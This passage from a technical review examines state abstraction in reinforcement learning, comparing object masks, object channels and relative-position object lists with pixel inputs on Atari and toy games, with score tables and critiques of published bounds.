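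A long history nearly identifies the agent's exact position, so the same history is less likely to recur elsewhere. For example, an agent that starts three steps from the goal will rarely make ten warm moves in a row, but one that starts 50 steps away should do so often.

When the agent started from its training positions, it made about two mistakes per attempt. This is almost the minimum, because it has to try at least two moves before it can know the direction. The number of mistakes grew with the distance to the goal, but no faster than the distance.

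### Four sources of error

Mustakim and Lehnert identify four reasons why an agent with merged input may act badly in a test.

- **Excessive merging:** The abstraction merges histories that need different actions, as one-step histories do in the warm–cold game.
- **Insufficient training:** The agent has too little experience to learn about every group.
- **Missing coverage:** The test leads the agent to groups that it rarely or never reached in training, as with long histories.
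- **Changed behaviour:** The same group has different rewards or consequences in the test, so the action that was best in training is no longer best.

Their main theorem bounds how far the agent's expected return in the test can fall below that of the best policy, assuming the agent has learned the best policy for the merged training task.

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [ m_r + (γ/2) V_max m_p + c_r + (γ/2) V_max c_p ]

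The terms m_r and m_p measure the merged model's errors in the rewards and transitions of the real test task. The terms c_r and c_p measure how much the merged test task differs from the merged training task. V_max is the highest possible return. The sum has two parts, one weighted by how often the best policy visits each situation in the test and the other by how often the agent's policy does.

Weighting errors this way improves on worst-case bounds because a large error in a situation that neither policy reaches adds nothing to the loss. This bound also doesn't grow with the number of merged groups, unlike Abel's corresponding bound for states with similar rewards and transitions.

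Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the benefit with a long corridor that has a reward at its left end. They merge all the positions except the rewarded one. These positions differ in value because some are further from the reward, so the abstraction meets only the most lenient of the five conditions, which offers no guarantee. But in the merged problem, moving left sometimes leads to the reward and moving right never does, so the agent still chooses correctly.

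However, the choice of weights also makes the quality of an abstraction depend on a policy. If the agent always moved right, it would never reach the reward, and merging the whole corridor into one state would appear to lose nothing. An abstraction derived from a poor policy may therefore omit detail that a better policy would need.

The theorem is mainly useful for separating errors that discarding detail can reduce from errors that it cannot. For calculating actual losses, it is no more useful than Abel's bound. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, if the merged model's transition probabilities are wrong by a total of 0.01 on average, the term for this error alone permits a loss of 99 out of a possible 100.

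### Is a smaller number of groups always better?

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude from their analysis that the loss follows a U-shaped curve. With too few groups, the agent cannot express a good policy. With too many, it meets unfamiliar groups in the test. To derive the curve, they assume that the agent's visits in training and in the test are spread over the groups at random, with every possible distribution equally likely. With n groups and T training steps, the expected share of test visits that fall in unseen groups is then

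(n − 1) / (T + n − 1).

After 1,000 training steps, this is 0.9% for 10 groups, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000.

The assumption is hard to defend. It treats training and test as unrelated, although both share the same environment and rules. It also implies that coverage depends only on the number of groups, so ten well-chosen groups would be no better than ten arbitrary ones. In the warm–cold game, the choice of groups matters a great deal, because the eight directions recur at every distance, while exact positions do not.

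The assumption also cannot hold at two levels of detail at once. Suppose every way of dividing the agent's visits among four groups is equally likely. If a designer merges the groups into two pairs, fairly even divisions between the pairs are more likely than lopsided ones. After ten training steps, the formula for two groups gives an unseen share of 9.1%, but the correct figure for the merged pairs is 3.8%. The formula is therefore unreliable for its intended purpose of comparing an abstraction with a coarser version of itself.

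An agent has visited a group if it visited any member of that group in training. Merging groups therefore can never increase the share of test visits that fall in unseen groups, whatever the distribution, so the argument about coverage doesn't need the formula.

The other half of the curve, where adding groups reduces the error from merging, has weaker support. For n groups and m actions, the proof in the appendix gives a reward error on the order of n^(−1/m), but the final result has 1/nᵐ instead. With 16 groups and four actions, the first is 0.5 and the second about 0.000015, so the error shrinks far too quickly under the published formula. The appendix also has a term for transitions, n^(−1/(nm)), which moves towards 1 as the number of groups grows. With four actions, it is 0.96 for 16 groups and 0.998 for 1,000, so it isn't evidence that the error falls. In the hallway with one merged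 row, adding states makes the transition error worse.

The warm–cold experiment is better evidence for the U-shape than the formula is. But it varies only the length of the history, so it doesn't compare good and bad groupings of the same size. The best setting allowed up to 4,096 groups, although eight directions would have been enough.

The dictionary also makes detail look more harmful than it is. If one signal in a long history is unfamiliar, the agent acts at random, even if it knows a nearly identical history. A neural network would probably respond to both histories similarly. Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that a small, finite set of groups is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks. Their argument supports this for agents that learn about each group separately, but a network can sometimes respond correctly to inputs it has never received.

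### What merging can and cannot fix

In a second example from Mustakim and Lehnert, an agent starts in a corridor and receives a sign that points left or right towards the goal, then receives nothing else informative. In training, it starts near the goal on either side. An abstraction with only three groups (left sign, right sign and goal) lets it act optimally from any distance. As the starting distance grows, an agent that uses its full history soon does no better than chance, because it has never encountered such long histories. But if the agent always starts on the same side in training, the abstraction doesn't help it on the other side, because it has never learned what the second sign means.

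The same distinction applies to zero-shot tests on altered Atari games. If the background colour changes, an agent with full-detail input faces screens that its training didn't cover. An object mask solves this by placing the altered screens in groups the agent met in training.

If a test changes the rules, a familiar input may require a different action. In the version of Pong with the motionless opponent, for example, a mask does not remove the change, because the opponent's behaviour is part of the game, not the background. The agent needs a policy that does not depend on how the opponent usually moves. An abstraction could enforce this by hiding the opponent, but the agent would lose information it might need to win points.

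## Do object masks beat pixels in learning speed, score and robustness?

The bounds in the last section are too loose to predict how an agent will perform in a real game, so researchers train agents on different inputs and compare the results. In most of the Atari experiments, hand-written software finds the objects, so researchers can study the effect of the input without building a good detector.

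### Adding object channels to the image

Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested object channels in the game Frostbite. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, avoids dangerous animals, and has to enter the finished igloo before freezing to death. The agent was Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. They gave it the usual four grey images and added eight object channels for each image, marking categories such as the player, the ice floes and the igloo. They enlarged the network's first layer to accept the extra channels and changed nothing else in the network.

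For comparison, they trained agents on the images alone and on the channels alone, with ten training runs for each input. The table shows average scores by amount of play. A day is 24 hours of human playing time, or about 1.3 million steps.

| Days of play | Images only | Images and channels | Channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,443 | 2,352 | 2,428 |
| 4 | 7,102 | 10,066 | 9,761 |
| 7 | 9,748 | 14,277 | 14,698 |

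Adding object masks to the images made no difference on the first day. But agents with both inputs scored slightly more after four days than agents with only images did after seven, and by the end they were 46% ahead. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Davidson and Lake also point out that agents with channels needed fewer than 10 million steps to pass the score that Rainbow's designers had reported after 200 million frames. This makes the gain look larger than it is, because 200 million frames are only 50 million steps, and the image-only agents had also almost reached the published score of about 10,000 after seven days (roughly 9 million steps). The table compares agents with the same amount of training, which is fairer.

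The improvement is evidence for adding structure rather than discarding detail, because agents with both inputs received everything the image-only agents did. The channels also restored some detail, because the software computed them from the full-resolution colour screen before shrinking them.

In Frostbite, discarding the image made no measurable difference once the agent had the channels. Agents with only the channels finished 421 points ahead of agents with both inputs, but that gap was much smaller than its standard error.

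This is unsurprising, because the agents with both inputs seem to have made little use of the image. Davidson and Lake blanked one channel at a time in the trained agents, and scores fell by similar amounts whether or not the agent also had the image. Blanking the player, the land, the floes or the igloo cut scores drastically. Blanking the edible animals raised the median score of the channels-only agents. Davidson and Lake suggest that these agents stopped chasing bonus points and focused on finishing levels.

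Davidson and Lake also looked for situations in which the agents' value estimates differed. At one stage of the game the background turns dark, and the image-only agents then failed to recognise the value of a finished igloo, although they had encountered this in training. When the researchers inserted a row of deadly crabs into a screen, the agents with channels lowered their estimates more the closer the crabs were, while the image-only agents did the opposite.

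Davidson and Lake also tested the agents with an alien from Space Invaders that no agent had encountered. They marked it as edible in one version and dangerous in another, and agents with channels responded appropriately to both. But the marking already indicated how to respond, so the result shows only that the agents relied on the channels.

*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already added one channel per detected object to the colour image, and every agent with these channels outperformed its counterpart without them.

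### Replacing the image with masks

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on 12 Atari games, comparing the usual grey image with five replacements: an object list, object channels without the image, and the three masks introduced earlier (appearance kept, white boxes and class shades). They trained three agents for each game and input, each for 10 million steps.

The object positions came from a tool that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) describe in *OCAtari*. It reads them from the console's memory, so the agents had almost perfect object detection, although small objects in Ms. Pac-Man could appear incorrectly in the masks.

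The table shows the scores in five of the 12 games.

| Game | Grey image | Appearance kept | White boxes | Class shades | Object channels | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 | – |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 | 49 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
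| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 | 378 |

Object channels scored well above the grey image in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, and roughly the same in most of the other games. Every input reached the maximum of 21 in Pong, and Boxing and Freeway also left little room for improvement. In Bowling, all six inputs scored between 62 and 69. The grey image had the highest average in Amidar, a maze game. The next section explains why object lists did badly in several games.

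Discarding what objects look like had no consistent effect on scores. The table includes two masks that show objects in the same places, but one keeps their appearance and the other replaces them with white boxes. Using white boxes raised the score by about half in Bank Heist, lowered it by almost a fifth in Ms. Pac-Man, and made no clear difference in the other three games.

Object channels show much the same information as the white boxes, but sorted by object type. In Ms. Pac-Man, this sorting raised the score from 4,833 to 7,188. It adds structure, but it also restores a detail the white boxes had removed, since the agent can again tell types of object apart.

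Some of these results depend on how Blüml and colleagues tested the agents. During training, the emulator ignored the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time and repeated the previous one. This common practice, known as sticky actions, stops agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Blüml and colleagues turned it off for the main tests. When they turned it back on, agents scored 745 in Space Invaders with the grey image and between 554 and 826 with the three masks, so most of the masks' advantage disappeared. Agents using object channels scored 1,557, more than double the grey-image score. The advantages in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man remained with sticky actions on or off.

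Without sticky actions, a tiny change to a game can also greatly affect an agent's score. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders one pixel to the right, the score with object channels rose from 988 to 2,171 without sticky actions, but only from 1,557 to 1,787 with them. Single results from the main tests therefore deserve some caution, even where the reported confidence intervals are narrow.

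Results on Frostbite suggest that the input may matter much less than the learning method. Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents scored between 47 and 63 in the main test, whichever of the six inputs they used, and below 300 with sticky actions. Davidson and Lake's Rainbow agents had scored almost 10,000 from images alone after a similar amount of training. Differences in how the two teams tested their agents can hardly explain such a large gap. Object channels helped Rainbow, which could already learn the game without them, but they didn't get PPO to learn it.

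### Do agents learn faster?

Blüml and colleagues originally claimed that masks reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Their tables support this only indirectly, because they report scores from the end of training. An agent that finishes well above the grey-image agent must have passed that agent's final score earlier in training. This suggests that masks speed up learning in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, but it doesn't show by how much. Where the final scores are equal, as in Pong, one agent might have reached 21 in a tenth of the time another took, and the tables would not show it.

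Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) changed the claim in the journal version of the study, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, which focuses on object channels rather than on masks in general. They report that object channels make agents much more robust to altered games and keep scores "competitive" in the original ones. They now report the gain in sample efficiency for agents that receive both object channels and pixels.

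Davidson and Lake had used the same arrangement, which discards nothing. Both studies therefore show that object channels can speed up learning when the designer adds them to the image, but neither shows that removing the image speeds it up further. In Davidson and Lake's experiment, agents without the image did slightly worse than those with it after four days and slightly better after seven.

The learning curves in *JAXtari* allow a more direct comparison between grey images and object lists. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 games for 10 million steps, with three runs for each input. They gave the object-list network about as many adjustable parameters as the image network, which makes the comparison fairer. However, their aim was to check that their rebuilt games behave like the originals. They note that the curves for the rebuilt games and the original console software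 "differ more" with object lists than with images, and they report no overall advantage for either input.

Derstroff and colleagues report overall scores across 13 games after 10 million steps, with five runs per input. The interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores was 0.69 for agents given grey images and 0.62 for agents with an ordinary network given an object list. The list supplies structure and discards nearly everything else, but the agents using it learned slightly less from the same amount of experience.

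### Changes in appearance

Masks have a clearer advantage when the game looks different from the one in training. Blüml and colleagues tested this zero-shot with HackAtari, which alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. It can recolour objects, move them, or change how they behave.

The table gives each score before and after a change of colour.

| Change | Grey image | Appearance kept | White boxes | Object channels |
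|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| Breakout: redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 |
| Riverraid: new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |

The grey-image agents lost more than a quarter of their score in Freeway and nearly all of it in Boxing and Riverraid. Removing only the background helped in three of the four games, but agents with this mask still lost points when the objects changed colour. Agents with white boxes or object channels were almost unaffected.

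The difference between the two masks is good evidence for discarding detail. Both show objects in the same places, so the extra robustness of the white boxes must come from leaving out the objects' appearance. This kept the score at 96 instead of 77 in Boxing, and at 349 instead of 171 in Breakout.

The result was almost guaranteed, though, because the policy received nearly the same input as in training. The masks show objects as white boxes whatever their colour, and the extraction tool finds objects by reading the console's memory, which doesn't depend on colour. Detecting objects in the image would be a harder test, because the detector might miss a ball in an unfamiliar colour. The experiment shows that the policy still works when objects change appearance, provided they are still detected correctly.

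Adding structure can also create a weakness. In one altered version of Amidar, the player's enemies look like pigs but behave as before. The score with object channels fell from 526 to 108, while the score with white boxes stayed at about 520 to 530. The original game sometimes turns the enemies into animals that the player can catch, so an agent that receives objects sorted by type may have learned to chase anything in the channel for these animals. White boxes hide the type, so the disguise makes no difference to an agent that sees only boxes.

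### The Pong shortcut

Object masks don't remove changes to a game's rules, because they leave the objects' behaviour as it is. The best-known example of such a change is the version of Pong in which the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball. The grey-image agent went from winning every point to losing more points than it won, even though this change should make the game easier.

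In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can take a shortcut and win by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Once the opponent stops, its paddle no longer shows where the ball is going, and the agent moves to the wrong place. An agent that had learned to follow the ball would be unaffected.

All six inputs scored 21 in the original game. Their scores against the motionless opponent varied enormously.

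| Input | Main test | 95% confidence interval | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image | −4.4 | −11 to 0 | −7.1 |
| Appearance kept | 20.0 | 20 to 20 | 12.1 |
| White boxes | 11.3 | −2 to 20 | 11.6 |
| Class shades | 8.3 | 3 to 14 | 2.6 |
| Object channels | 12.4 | −1 to 20 | 16.9 |
| Object list | −21.0 | −21 to −21 | −19.3 |

Agents given masks or channels did much better than the others, but discarding detail doesn't seem to be the reason. If it were, the simplest inputs should have done best. In the main test, the mask that keeps the most detail did best, and agents given the object list, which keeps the least, lost every point.

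All of these inputs show the opponent's paddle, so an agent can still use the shortcut. Pong also has a plain background, so a mask that keeps the objects' appearance removes very little. Such a small change to the image seems unlikely to make an agent follow the ball.

Chance may account for part of the difference, since each input had only three runs. Watching the opponent and watching the ball work equally well during training, so an agent could learn to do either. The intervals for white boxes and object channels range from about −2 to 20, which is consistent with some agents having learned to follow the ball and others not. The leading mask's advantage also disappeared with sticky actions, when object channels did best.

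The learning method matters too. C51, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average, scored 18 from ordinary grey images in the main test but only 1.3 with sticky actions. The Pong results are therefore strong evidence that an agent can get a perfect score by relying on a shortcut, but weaker evidence about which input prevents this.

### Other changes in the rules

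Masks brought no such improvement in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In one altered version, all the cars have stopped at the edge of the screen, leaving the road clear. The agents scored 30 to 33 in the original game, but in this version they scored 7 with the grey image, 8 with object channels, and between 0 and 5 with the other inputs. The masks still contain the cars, so a row of stationary cars is as unfamiliar to an agent with masks as to one with images.

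When the cars stopped and started again, scores fell by more than half with every input. By contrast, scores fell by no more than 5% with any input when the player in Bowling began closer to the pins, or when the cities in Bank Heist appeared in random order. Blüml and colleagues conclude that masks protect against changes in appearance but leave agents sensitive to changes in the game's logic. A later section discusses the altered river in Riverraid and the later mazes in Ms. Pac-Man, where the masks had removed the scenery.

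Deep agents often fail when a game is made easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used HackAtari to show that agents can fail on simplified versions of games they had mastered, even though people find these versions easier. The PPO agents in *JAXtari* also lost performance in most altered games, including simplified ones.

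A drop in score does not always reveal a shortcut, however. Delfosse and colleagues warn in *JAXtari* that some modifications change a game's objective, its difficulty or its best policy. Their measure of performance change allows for part of this by subtracting the score of random play separately in each version:

change = [(new score − random play in the new game) − (old score − random play in the old game)] / |old score − random play in the old game|

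A value of 0 means that the agent is as far above random play as before, and −1 means that it does no better than random play. Blüml and colleagues are less careful with their human-normalised scores. They assume that a person would score the same in the altered game as in the original, and acknowledge that they did not test this.

HackAtari can also only change what the console keeps in its memory. In the game Kangaroo, it can remove the monkeys but cannot move the ladders. *JAXtari* rewrites the games' code and can do both, so it allows a wider range of tests.

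### Computing time

An input that lets an agent learn in fewer steps may still make training take longer. Blüml and colleagues' agents took about two and a half to three times as long per step with object channels as with the grey image. To save time overall, an agent with object channels would have to reach a given score in less than about 40% of the steps needed with the grey image.

Davidson and Lake's agents saved less than that. They needed about four days of play instead of seven, or 57% of the steps. They used a different network and training method, so the two figures can't be combined exactly, but they show how an agent can learn from fewer steps and still take longer to train.

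Object lists, by contrast, speed up training but have no clear advantage in learning per step. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues' agents complete 100 million steps on one graphics processor in an average of 8 minutes with object lists and 32 with images. Object lists save the time needed to draw the screen. They also need less memory per game, so the processor can run 8,192 games at once instead of 2,048.

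These long runs are a poor test of sample efficiency because the number of parallel games affects learning. PPO updates its policy after collecting a batch of experience from all the games. With more games, each batch is larger, so the agent gets fewer rounds of updates from the same total number of steps. If each game ran for 128 steps between updates, as in the shorter experiments, the image agents would have about 380 rounds in 100 million steps and the object-list agents about 95.

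Faster software also helps agents that learn from images. One PPO agent in *JAXtari* passed 150,000 points in Seaquest after 100 million steps, which took 43 minutes. Blüml and colleagues' grey-image agents needed at least two hours for 10 million steps. Where a fast simulator is available, giving an agent more practice with images can take less work than building a better input. This helps only in games where scores keep rising with practice, and in many games they level off well before 100 million steps.

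The speed of object lists also depends on a simulator that already supplies every object's position. An agent that starts from a camera image has to detect the objects first, and the time this takes would reduce any time saved.

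## Why can a list of objects do worse than pixels?

The agents that Blüml and colleagues trained on object lists scored far lower than those they trained on grey images in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Riverraid. An object list should be easier to learn from, because it contains the exact position of every object, while an agent given an image has to find the objects itself.

In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with object channels scored more than four times as much as agents with the list. Both inputs contain each object's type and position, and both leave out the maze, so missing scenery doesn't explain the gap. The main difference is that object channels keep every object in its place on the screen, while the list gives its position as coordinates. Blüml and colleagues emphasise this property of object channels in the journal version of their study. They blame excessive compression for the list's lower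 scores, saying it removes the spatial relations between objects, but an agent can still work out the distance between two objects by subtracting their coordinates.

Derstroff and colleagues tested whether those numbers are the problem by training agents on 13 Atari games with two kinds of list. One gives positions relative to a fixed point on the screen, such as the top left corner, and the other relative to an object in the game, usually the player.

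### One arrangement, many coordinates

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole screen, so a filter that responds to a ball just above a paddle does so anywhere, even where that pattern was rare in training. In a list of screen coordinates, the same arrangement has different numbers in each place, and nothing built into the list links them.

Derstroff and colleagues give an example from Asterix, a game in which the player collects items such as cauldrons from several horizontal platforms. The table gives positions as (row, column).

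| | Player | Cauldron | Cauldron minus player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Scene 2 | (3, 4) | (3, 9) | (0, 5) |

In both scenes, the cauldron is five columns to the player's right, and the player should respond in the same way. The two scenes have no screen coordinate in common, so an agent may have to learn the response twice. After the subtraction, the scenes are identical. Offsets helped in the same way on the empty grid, where they reduced 9,900 cases to 360.

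The object that the others are measured from is the anchor. If object i has type cᵢ, position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ, and the anchor has position p_a and velocity v_a, the entry for object i becomes

(cᵢ, pᵢ − p_a, vᵢ − v_a).

The anchor stays in the list with a position and velocity of zero. If the whole scene moves by some amount b, the list doesn't change, because

(pᵢ + b) − (p_a + b) = pᵢ − p_a.

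The distance between any two other objects remains recoverable, since

(pᵢ − p_a) − (pⱼ − p_a) = pᵢ − pⱼ.

For instance, if Scene 1 also has a lyre at (2, 3), its relative position is (1, 3). Subtracting this from the cauldron's relative position, (0, 5), gives (−1, 2), which is also the difference between the two objects' screen coordinates.

The relative list discards the anchor's own position and velocity on the screen, but the agent can work both out if the list includes an object that never moves. Derstroff and colleagues note that most of their environments contain such an object. In those environments the two lists hold practically the same information during training, so a difference in learning comes from how the list expresses that information, not from discarding detail.

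A network could learn to do the subtraction. A single unit can compute the horizontal distance with a weight of 1 on the cauldron's column and −1 on the player's. But the network has to learn these weights from experience, and a policy may work without them in the places the agent has visited.

### Scores on 13 games

Derstroff and colleagues used PPO to train three kinds of agent. Two took each list as input, one with a simple network and the other with a transformer. The third used a convolutional network and the usual grey images. The simple network joins all the entries in a list into one long vector, with each object in a fixed place. The transformer processes each object separately, then updates each object's features using a weighted mix of the others' features (attention), and finally averages the features of all the objects.

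The table shows the interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores. The grey-image agent scored 0.69.

| List | Simple network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Relative to the player | 0.77 | 1.10 |

Relative positions helped both networks, but they helped the transformer far more. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that a transformer can use each relative entry on its own and then combine the results. With screen coordinates, no single entry shows where an object is relative to the player, so the transformer has to work this out through attention.

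The average scores in eight of the games show how uneven the benefit was.

| Game | Grey image | Simple, screen | Simple, relative | Transformer, screen | Transformer, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,800 | 1,226 | 1,265 | 10,848 | 213,542 |
| Boxing | 92 | 93 | 91 | −11 | 90 |
| Breakout | 205 | 131 | 193 | 323 | 330 |
| Gopher | 1,149 | 2,611 | 6,808 | 2,866 | 7,985 |
| Kangaroo | 6,188 | 4,344 | 3,756 | 4,946 | 3,526 |
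| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,907 | 2,399 | 3,643 | 217 | 2,449 |
| Pong | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Tennis | −6 | 8 | 22 | 12 | 18 |

Some of the transformer's gain from relative positions only made up for its failure with screen coordinates. It had learned almost nothing from those coordinates in Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, and relative positions raised its performance to about the level that the simple network had reached with screen coordinates.

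Despite the relative list's aggregate of 1.10, the grey-image agent had the higher average score in eight of the 13 games and tied in Freeway. The transformer with relative positions led only in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis, but by large margins. The interquartile mean limits the effect of a single enormous score like the one in Asterix, but when a few games move from low scores to very high ones, they change which scores make up the middle half.

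Kangaroo and Pong were the only games in which relative positions lowered the transformer's average score. In Kangaroo, the difference comes from one run with screen coordinates that scored 12,680. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without the paddle's position on the screen. But the simple network scored 18 with the same list of relative positions, so missing information is unlikely to be the main cause.

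Whether a list of screen coordinates works better than an image can depend on the network. Jankovics, Garcia Ortiz and Alonso (2022), in *Efficient entity-based reinforcement learning*, trained agents on Pong with a list of coloured regions and their screen coordinates. After 5.5 million steps, a graph network, which passes information between objects, scored 6.57, while an image network scored −10.07. A third network, which received the same list but did not pass information between objects, scored −10.19.

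Pong is also an easy case for screen coordinates because the player's paddle moves only up and down. The same arrangement of objects can therefore recur at different heights, but not all over the screen. Derstroff and colleagues' two agents that used screen coordinates both scored 18 in Pong, slightly more than their agent that used grey images.

### Shifted screens and shuffled lists

Derstroff and colleagues then tested the trained agents zero-shot after shifting the whole scene, shuffling the order of the objects in the list, or altering the games with HackAtari. The table shows how much performance each agent lost.

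| Agent | Shifted scene | Shuffled list | HackAtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image | 88% | – | 7% |
| Simple network, screen coordinates | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | about 1% | about 0% | 4% |

They shifted the scene by trimming a random part of the screen's empty border, so nothing disappeared. Ten of the 13 games had enough empty border for this. For agents with lists, they added the same offset to every object's coordinates. The subtraction cancels the offset, so the relative lists were identical to those in training and the small losses are due to chance. The experiment is more informative about the other agents. In Pong, the transformer with screen coordinates fell from 18 to −15 and the grey-image agent from 17 to −19.

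The grey-image agent's filters work the same way everywhere, but in the standard image network, the layers after the filters have separate weights for each position. A shift therefore sends the filters' outputs to weights trained on different inputs. The network can still detect a ball in a new place without responding to it correctly, which can explain the agent's loss.

The networks' design also explains the results of shuffling. The transformer averages over the objects, so their order can't affect its output. The simple network relies on each object being in its usual place in the vector, and its Pong score dropped from 18 to −21 when the objects in either list were shuffled. An agent with a simple network therefore needs a detector that always returns the objects in the same order.

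### Why did the pixel agent survive HackAtari?

Grey-image agents lost nearly all their points in some of the games Blüml and colleagues altered, compared with a loss of 7% in the games Derstroff and colleagues altered. The choice of alterations explains much of the gap. Derstroff and colleagues made one change to each of ten games, and none was a simple recolouring. In Boxing, they swapped the fighters' positions, and the grey-image agent's score went from 92 to 91. Blüml and colleagues recoloured the fighters instead, and their agent lost nearly all its points. In Pong, Derstroff and colleagues hid the opponent, which made no difference to the grey-image agent. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent motionless, their agent lost more points than it won.

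Where the two studies made similar changes, they found similar effects. Turning the enemies in Amidar into pigs hardly affected the grey-image agent in either study. Later mazes in Ms. Pac-Man lowered the agent's score by 82% to 97% in one study and by 88% in the other.

The interquartile mean also hides some of the losses, because it drops the worst quarter of results. Besides its loss in Ms. Pac-Man, Derstroff and colleagues' grey-image agent lost 84% of its score in Frostbite when they moved the ice floes, yet these two games out of ten have almost no effect on the overall figure. A plain average of the ten games, calculated from their published scores, gives a loss of about 18% for the grey-image agent and 12% for the transformer with relative positions.

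Derstroff and colleagues' formula subtracts the lowest possible score, which also makes some failures look milder. That score is −100 in Boxing, so an agent that falls from 96 to −2, as Blüml and colleagues' agent did, loses only half its performance by this measure, although it has gone from winning easily to losing narrowly. An agent that never learned a game can appear perfectly robust. The transformer with screen coordinates, for example, scored −11 in both versions of Boxing, which counts as no loss.

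The 7% figure is therefore weak evidence that image agents are robust in general. The drops in score among agents with screen coordinates are more interesting, because most of these changes don't just shift the scene. When the opponent in Pong disappeared, the transformer's score with screen coordinates fell from 18 to −20 and the simple network's from 18 to −19. With relative positions, they still scored 14 and 18. When the cars in Freeway stopped, the two networks' scores with screen coordinates fell from 31 to 8 and 0, while those with relative positions stayed at 32. Relative positions cancel out an offset, but that can't explain these differences. The agents with relative positions seem to have learned policies that depended less on what the opponent and the cars usually did.

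### Choosing the anchor

Derstroff and colleagues built a simple game called Tag to test how much the choice of anchor matters. The player moves around a square arena with sides of 10 units and catches a fleeing target by coming within one unit of it. Five distractors move like the target, but the player earns nothing for catching them, and two landmarks stand still. After each catch, the target and the distractors reappear elsewhere. The score is the number of catches in 500 steps.

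Objects in Tag face in a particular direction, so the relative list also rotates the scene to match the anchor's heading θ. An object at (x, y) gets the new coordinates

x′ = (x − x_a) cos θ + (y − y_a) sin θ

y′ = −(x − x_a) sin θ + (y − y_a) cos θ,

where (x_a, y_a) is the anchor's position. Suppose the player is at (2, 3) facing up and the target is at (2, 5). The target's new coordinates are (2, 0), or two units straight ahead. If the player is at (6, 6) facing right and the target is at (8, 6), the result is again (2, 0). The full formula adjusts the velocities for the anchor's movement and turning, so even the landmarks appear to move.

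Derstroff and colleagues trained agents for 3 million steps, with five runs for each anchor.

| Positions measured from | Transformer | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The arena itself (absolute) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Measuring positions from a fixed landmark protects an agent against shifts as well as measuring them from the player does, because the offset still cancels. But the agent learns no better than it does with absolute coordinates. The landmark never moves, so subtracting its position changes every coordinate by a fixed amount, and the same chase still looks different in each part of the arena.

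All five lists also contain essentially the same information. An agent could use the two landmarks to work out where everything is in the arena, except that it couldn't tell whether the whole scene had been rotated by half a turn, which makes no difference to the game. Yet the transformer's score ranged from 0.7 to 22.4 across them. This is strong evidence that the way a list expresses positions can greatly affect an agent's score, even when the list discards nothing relevant.

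In simulated Foosball (table football), Derstroff and colleagues chose the ball as the anchor because the agent controls 11 figures on four rods and no single figure is "the player". They trained five agents of each type for about 6.6 billion steps, mostly on simplified tables that used only some of the rods. They then played every agent against every agent of the other types, for a total of 50,000 goals per pair of types.

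The transformer with relative positions conceded only 73 goals to the transformer with absolute positions and 330 to a simple network. The simple network beat the transformer with absolute positions by 46,105 goals to 3,895. But it received the positions and velocities of the rods and the position of the ball instead of an object list, so comparing it with either transformer mixes several differences. The match between the two transformers isolates the effect of the coordinates, though its lopsided score may reflect how little the transformer learned from absolute positions more than how well the winner plays.

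### Unfamiliar numbers of objects

A simple network's input has a fixed number of places, nine in Tag. A transformer accepts a list of any length, but it may not act well when the length changes. Derstroff and colleagues trained agents with five distractors and tested them with none, one and ten. With the player as the anchor, the transformer made 21.9, 22.1 and 22.5 catches respectively, about the same as in training. This test is fairly easy, because agents should always ignore distractors.

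A change in the number of relevant objects is harder for agents to handle. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights enemies. Easier versions of the game have more resources and fewer enemies than harder ones. The score combines the success rates on 22 achievements and gives extra weight to progress on rare ones.

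The study's agents received images rather than object lists. The most successful object-centric agent divided the image into patches and used attention to relate them, so it added some structure but discarded nothing. The image always shows the squares around the player, so every agent had a player-centred view. The table compares the patch agent with a standard image network after 1 million steps, with ten runs of each.

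| Training version → test version | Image network | Patch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four times easier → normal | 13.1 → 8.8 | 18.6 → 12.8 |
| Four times easier → four times harder | 14.6 → 3.0 | 17.8 → 4.9 |
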